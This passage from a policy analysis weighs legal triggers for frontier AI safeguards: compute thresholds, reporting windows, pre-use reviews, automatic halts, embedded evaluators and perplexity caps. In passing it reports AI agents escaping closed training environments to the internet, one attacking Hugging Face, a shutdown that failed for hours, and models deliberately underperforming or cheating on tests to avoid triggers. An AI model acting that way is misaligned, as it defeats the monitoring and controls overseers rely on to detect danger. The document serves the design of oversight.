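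Compute thresholds have the advantage that they usually trigger legal duties before the takeoff, but they may miss later progress from software. Tadepalli cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the training compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 28 months. If software progress halved the requirement every 10 days instead, the same reduction would take about 33 days. A new company could then build a model as capable as today's best without reaching the American threshold.

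In an older projection from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations training takes, so the projection overstates how quickly models would fall below a threshold counted in operations.

Small companies may find it hard to take advantage of efficiency gains. Tadepalli also cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. Only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If future improvements are similar, they will mainly help companies that already train very large models, and those companies are already covered.

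A company covered by SB 53 can still produce a model that the law doesn't cover. If a large developer used better algorithms to train a new model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of SB 53's threshold, it would still have its general framework duties but might not have to report an accident involving that model. An improved version of an older frontier model would be harder to exclude, because the law adds the computing used for later modifications to the computing used for the original training.

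### Automatic stops and faster testing

A law can also remove premise 4 by requiring the company to stop before anyone decides what a warning means. If a test result above W automatically suspends training and internal use, the time for committee meetings, reports and engineering work no longer counts toward the lag. Only detection does. Let a be the time between tests and τ the time a test takes. An automatic stop arrives before the dangerous level if:

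d × log₂(H/W) > a + τ

With a doubling time of 10 days, a fourfold buffer lasts 20 days. A company that tested every five days and got its results in three would stop within eight days. The invented company waited 109 days for a positive test, so an automatic stop alone would not have been enough. The stop also depends on the quality of the test, and a model that deliberately underperformed could avoid triggering it.

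When a human decision comes late, the outcome depends on the default. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal a developer may release its model if the government's test isn't finished on time. If the developer had to wait instead, a slow test would delay the release rather than allow an untested one. The default matters for internal use too, though a law that covers only release would not affect internal use.

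Premise 2 can also be challenged, because AI could speed up regulators' work as well as developers'. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help auditors and perhaps, in some cases, to do the auditing itself. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes letting AI forecasters with access to laboratories trigger legal duties before a dangerous capability appears. If the lag shrank in proportion to the time each doubling takes, a trigger that worked at the start of a takeoff would keep working.

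Parts of the lag would probably not shrink that fast. Officials have to trust the AI that does the testing, companies have a right to contest penalties, and some tests must run for as long as the attacks they simulate. But routine tests and alerts don't need a hearing. Automation could shorten the lag enough to keep many after-the-fact rules workable in a takeoff lasting a year or two, though it would help less in a takeoff lasting a few weeks unless the safeguards themselves were automatic.

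### What takeoff models can show

The models can show which assumptions are enough to defeat a trigger. For example, if each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, one can calculate when a 60-day lag becomes too long. The models can't yet show that a trigger will be defeated, because their results depend heavily on quantities nobody has measured well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It criticizes the larger model for being so sensitive to one parameter, which governs whether time-horizon doublings get easier, that changing it alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

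Tadepalli's results are similarly sensitive. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress (how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run) produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of it would narrow the range of results more than those of any other input to the model.

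In 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to forecast when coding would be automated. The methods gave similar dates, which is some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. They therefore estimate the pace of progress a law would have to deal with, but can't be used to test whether the law would slow it down.

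None of these models gives a value for H/W. They forecast research speed, efficiency or milestones such as automated coding, not how many doublings separate a useful warning from a particular catastrophe. Two legislators could accept the same 10-day doubling time and still disagree about whether a rule works, because one expects the danger to begin two doublings (20 days) after the warning and the other expects ten (100 days).

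Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and that he expected little direct evidence about takeoffs in the following year. He also worried that the cost of longer tasks might force METR to stop measuring time horizons by 2027. METR hasn't stopped yet, but if it did, regulators could lose the measurement they would need to tell steady exponential growth from the start of a takeoff.

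## Rules that would act earlier, and what they cost

Legislators can shorten the lag without first settling how fast a takeoff would be. Of the invented company's 205 days, 109 passed before anyone saw what the model could do, and no legal deadline applied to those days. Many of the remedies that companies, researchers and members of Congress proposed in 2026 would apply during that early period. They tend to be more burdensome than a tighter deadline because they apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

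### Faster and fuller reports

A shorter reporting window is the least burdensome remedy and probably the weakest. It reduces only the time between a decision and a report. In the invented example, an earlier report alone would not have put the safeguards in place any sooner.

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote a reporting standard that also changes what triggers a company's duty to report. Under it, a company first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the company asks whether its safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) still holds. If something has undermined it, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days. The company also reports every three months, in case many small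 changes have added up to a large one.

The invented company based its safety case on its January test, and the case was no longer valid after 30 April, when the team watched the model break into test systems. An update would have been due on 14 May, six days before the committee reached its conclusion and 47 days before the quarterly summary. The same standard calls for a new safety case after a significant and unforeseen security incident. If OpenAI had classified its agents' escape to the internet as such an incident on 26 May, a report would have been due on 9 June, 32 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

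But the company decides what counts as significant. In June, OpenAI's staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. The IAPS standard is also voluntary, so it would mostly help companies that already want to report well and regulators who want to know what a good report contains.

Other proposals would have companies report how much of their research AI is doing. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A month earlier, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies.

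Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives examples of what companies could disclose: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The IAPS standard adds a comparison of the computing power used for experiments that models design with that used for experiments that people design. If the models' share rose from 20% to 60% in a quarter, officials would have reason to expect faster progress even without an alarming test result, though they still wouldn't know which dangerous ability to expect.

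### Permission before training, staff use or release

A law can also require a company to justify a risky step before taking it. A slow committee then delays the company's own work, whereas it delays the safeguards when they are triggered only after the fact.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

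A review on 1 February, when the invented company's engineers started using the model, could have found the ability after 21 days instead of 109, but only with a new test using tools as good as April's. Reviewers who only checked the paperwork would have seen a recent, honestly reported and reassuring result.

Requiring permission before training would act earlier still, but the model wouldn't exist yet to be tested, so the decision would have to rest on the size of the planned run or on a forecast. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer.

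Several federal proposals would require permission or let the government refuse it. None is law, and any that passes Congress will need President Trump's signature. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

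- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to follow.

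The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come late for internal risks, since the invented company's staff had already used the model for 212 days when it was released. The SAFE AI Act covers more of what happens inside the company, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of tasks models can handle would double about five times in that period, to roughly 32 times its starting length.

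*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues for requiring approval before release. It proposes a defined safety standard, an independent audit against it, a regulator that can block a release, and incident reporting afterwards. Developers would win approval by producing evidence of safety instead of bargaining over the standard. That seems an advantage over rules that let companies write their own thresholds.

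Other drafts would displace state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from regulating model development for three years. If a federal law overrode state laws immediately but its own duties started 18 months later, companies would face fewer rules during those 18 months than they do now. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released another framework on catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House,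 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Lawsuits normally come after an injury, so making them easier would shorten the lag only by making companies more careful beforehand.

### Tests at set steps of training

A company that tests only before release can miss months of change in a model's abilities. A rule could instead require tests at fixed intervals, such as every two weeks or each time total training compute grows by half. This would limit the time between a new ability appearing and a test detecting it.

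Suppose the invented company had repeated its 4 January test every two weeks. The next test would have fallen on 18 January, seven days after the model gained the ability. If the later steps had taken just as long, the lag would have been 103 days instead of 205. The other 96 days would still have been spent deciding, reporting and installing safeguards, because more frequent testing doesn't shorten those steps.

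The drawback of testing depends on whether training stops during a test. If a test takes three days and the company pauses after every 14 days of training, it loses about 18% of its time (3 out of every 17 days). If training continues, the company loses little time, but each result applies to a version of the model that is three days old. Continuing is probably the better choice at today's pace, but it might not be in a fast takeoff.

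The choice of step also matters, because steps based only on pretraining compute would miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning. No schedule of tests during training would catch an ability that appears when someone later writes better scaffolding. Companies that must test often are also tempted to use cheap tests. A weak test every two weeks could have missed the model's hacking ability just as the January test did, and the repeated negative results would have looked reassuring.

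### Safety buffers

A safety buffer starts the duty at a lower level of capability, which gives the company more time to respond, but it doesn't shorten any stage of the lag. The buffer has to last longer than the lag, so its size is easy to calculate for a given pace of progress.

Suppose the danger begins when a model can carry out a 40-hour cyberattack, and a company takes 205 days to respond. If the length of attack that models can carry out doubles every 110 days, the duty has to start at about 11 hours, and if it doubles every 55 days, at about 3 hours. A threshold that low would cover many models that pose no serious threat.

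OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest frontier run on hold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety.

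This is some evidence that a company will accept a costly delay when its information is incomplete. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, and the same preliminary result might have led to a milder response without it.

### Thresholds met by forecast

Anthropic counts expected as well as observed progress toward its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In November, the company declared the threshold met based on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

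A rule that applies once a company expects to reach a threshold avoids disputes over whether it has already reached it. METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the acceleration had reached the required factor of two, so a company that had to observe that factor could have disputed the figure for months. Under Anthropic's rule, the company only had to conclude that the factor would soon pass two, which is easier when the estimate is already close and rising.

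The declaration may still have come late, because it came 118 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the threshold. A forecast gives early warning only if someone makes it early and is willing to act on it.

Companies can also misjudge their own models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A legal duty based on OpenAI's own forecast would probably have failed for the same reason.

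Regulators could act earlier by using forecasts made outside the companies. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtests six forecasting methods, checking them against results that are already known. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or a model's release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. A regulator could run such a method on public data without asking a company's permission. But forecasts that extrapolate a trend will lag when the trend breaks, and public data leave out the newest internal models. Abaluck's proposal for AI forecasters with inside access would address the missing data, if companies granted that access.

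California may already be able to enforce a threshold of this kind, because SB 53 binds large developers to their published frameworks. But the state would have to prove what the company expected, and it could not do that if the company had made no forecasts. A workable rule would need to require companies to make and record forecasts at fixed dates.

### Outside evaluators with continuous access

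An evaluator who works inside a company all year doesn't have to wait for a release or a quarterly summary. Continuous access can shorten three stages of the delay because the evaluator can run tests, challenge the company's reading of a result and tell the authorities directly. It would shorten the last stage only if the evaluator could also order the company to act.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's measures of pace. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI to work towards embedded evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would require access by law and use government evaluators.

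METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn from internal data, though its redactions also show the limits of access that depends on a company's invitation. Government staff would be more independent, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies would compete with the government to hire them.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that society mostly trusts the laboratories to make the automation of AI research go well. SB 53 does little to change that, because it holds companies to plans they write themselves. Embedded evaluators could at least check whether a company follows its plan, and in May they might have connected the warning signs that separate OpenAI teams saw.

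### Automatic halts

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a closed training environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already upgraded its test security after the Hugging Face attack. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

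OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails, which matters because September's failure left the model running.

Going from two and a half hours to 35 seconds makes a shutdown about 257 times faster, but the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. In June OpenAI's staff had an alert and decided not to stop the test, so a faster shutdown would have made no difference. For at least one kind of event, staff no longer have to make that decision. OpenAI's training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

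An automatic halt works best for dangerous actions, such as a model reaching the internet, which is unusually easy to define and detect. There is no comparable signal when a model learns enough biology to help make a weapon, so tests are still needed for dangerous abilities.

Constant monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's classifiers, small programs that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity, sample every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, and a legislator could require something similar of every large developer. US lawmakers are already pushing for "kill switches", according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Such a law should probably cover detection as well as the switch, and require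 companies to rehearse a shutdown, because having a shutdown plan on paper did not prevent the failure in September.

OpenAI said its 11-day pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By the growth formula given earlier, the length of tasks rivals' models could do would have grown by about 7% in that time. That is a modest loss from one pause, but a company that paused after every doubtful alert would soon fall behind.

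### Capability limits measured by perplexity

In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

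OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. A company measures perplexity after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge body of text but has not yet had the reinforcement learning that turns it into a useful agent. A limit on perplexity would therefore apply before some of the model's abilities exist.

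Perplexity also has an advantage over compute as a threshold. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good text predictor with a tenth of the operations, the new model has the same perplexity despite using less compute. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity calls perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

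In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a limit on it would push companies towards more of that training.

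The record supports the objection about missing abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated them the same. If the scores are points on the Epoch index, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

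Companies might also game a limit by making a model look worse at predicting text than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be excellent at everything else. Companies could find subtler tricks. Even without gaming, scores are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

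More reinforcement learning could also make models harder to control, since it has its own alignment problems. While a limit held back pretraining, companies could look for better training methods, an objection that Lorica also attributes to Anthropic. Their models' capabilities might then jump when the limit rose.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to estimate how much a cap could slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index still rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A cap could therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress; the 95% interval for the remaining pace is 0.35 to 0.75 of the original. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a cap left them no other option.

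Halving the pace would still give slow institutions much more time to act, even if they worked no faster. If growth in time horizons slowed in the same proportion, METR's 110-day doubling time would become about 212 days, and a fourfold safety buffer would last about 420 days instead of 220.

OpenAI's proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It did suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

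### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that lawmakers who act early often misjudge what matters, and their rules are hard to change. Compute thresholds seemed sensible when capability depended mostly on the size of a training run, and they remain in law even though much capability now comes from other sources. OpenAI knows its own models and can change its policies at will, yet by August 2026 it had found that a safety framework mostly dating from December 2023 no longer fitted what it was building. A legislature with less information would probably have done worse, and it would need another vote to correct its mistakes.

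False alarms also do lasting damage. Engineers who have dealt with 50 harmless alerts may give the next one less attention. A regulator that repeatedly holds back harmless models will lose the trust it needs when it finds a dangerous one, and companies will have better arguments for abolishing it.

Earlier rules also burden useful work. The ability that makes a model dangerous to a hospital's network can help the hospital find its weak points before attackers do, so withholding the model can leave flaws unfixed for longer. Large companies can absorb a 20% increase in computing costs more easily than small ones, so strict rules might leave fewer companies in control of frontier AI.

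Finally, a power to block models based on a forecast is hard to challenge in court, because the predicted harm hasn't happened and the block may prevent it. Officials could use such a power to punish a company they disliked. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks. Critics answered that this would let companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. If the report is accurate, the draft would hold the government to a stricter standard of evidence than Anthropic applied to itself in November, which is consistent only for someone who trusts companies more than officials to act on a forecast.

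In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". Their answer is to trust companies to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to verify it. They argue that California will also have to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

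*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) explains that if lawmakers postpone a transparency law because the evidence is thin, they also postpone the evidence the law would have produced. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger against a ban on training than against a duty to run tests and share the results. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends that governments prepare now and specify in advance the level of automated AI research that would pose severe risks, even though nobody is sure they will need to slow development.

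### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a regulator tests 200 model versions in a year. Ten are dangerous, meaning someone could get them to carry out a 40-hour cyberattack, and the other 190 are harmless. Some versions score too low because testers fail to draw out their full abilities, and others score too high because they cheat. When a version scores above the warning level, the company must stop using it for 30 days. These figures are all invented.

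| Warning level | Dangerous versions caught | Harmless versions stopped | Share of stops that are justified | Total delay to harmless versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 5 of 10 | 4 of 190 | 56% | 120 days |
| 20 hours | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 30% | 570 days |
| 10 hours | 10 of 10 | 57 of 190 | 15% | 1,710 days |

Lowering the level from 40 hours to 20 catches three more dangerous versions and stops 15 more harmless ones, or five for each dangerous version. Lowering it again to 10 hours catches two more dangerous versions and stops 38 more harmless ones, or 19 for each dangerous version. The second step is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous version is at least 19 times as bad as stopping a harmless one for a month.

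People who agree about the test can reasonably disagree about the threshold, because the best choice depends on the expected loss from a missed version and the cost of a delay. If a missed version leads to an attack that costs $1 billion, and a month's delay costs a company $20 million, the ratio is 50 and the regulator should choose 10 hours. If the delay costs $100 million, the ratio is 10 and the regulator should choose 20 hours. If only one missed version in 20 would lead to such an attack, the expected loss is $50 million. Even with the $20 million delay, the ratio is then 2.5, and the regulator should stay at 40 hours.

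A shorter initial stop improves the choice. Suppose a score above 10 hours leads only to a three-day stop and a closer test, and that test clears 50 of the 57 harmless versions and wrongly clears one dangerous one. The other versions stay out of use for the remaining 27 days. The regulator then catches nine dangerous versions, and the total delay to harmless ones is 360 days (57 × 3 + 7 × 27). This catches more dangerous versions than the 20-hour level and delays harmless ones less. The benefit depends on the closer test being different enough to catch what the first one missed. If a model can deliberately underperform on both, the second test adds little.

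### Which delays each remedy shortens

| Remedy | Stage of the lag it shortens | Main cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter reporting window | Decision to report | More minor reports to read | Nobody acts on the report |
| IAPS standard | Positive test to decision; decision to report | Staff time | The company judges a change insignificant |
| Disclosure of AI's role in research | None directly; warns of faster progress | Competitors may learn from it | It does not identify the next dangerous ability |
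| Review before staff use | Ability to positive test; safeguards come before use | Delay to every new internal model | Reviewers rely on an old or weak test |
| Approval before release | None for internal use; safeguards come before release | Delay to harmless products | Harm occurs before release |
| Tests at set steps of training | Ability to positive test | Computing power, and time if training pauses | Tests are frequent but weak |
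| Safety buffer | None; gives more time to respond | More harmless models stopped | Nobody knows where the danger begins |
| Threshold met by forecast | Ability to positive test, since no positive test is needed | Restrictions on abilities that may never appear | The forecast is late or too low |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Every stage up to the report | Skilled staff and security risks | The company limits what they see or publish |
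| Automatic halt | Report to safeguards; for some events, the decision too | About 20% more computing power for OpenAI's monitoring | Monitoring misses the event or the switch fails |
| Perplexity limit | None; slows progress | Slower development of useful models | Companies game the measure or improve models in other ways |
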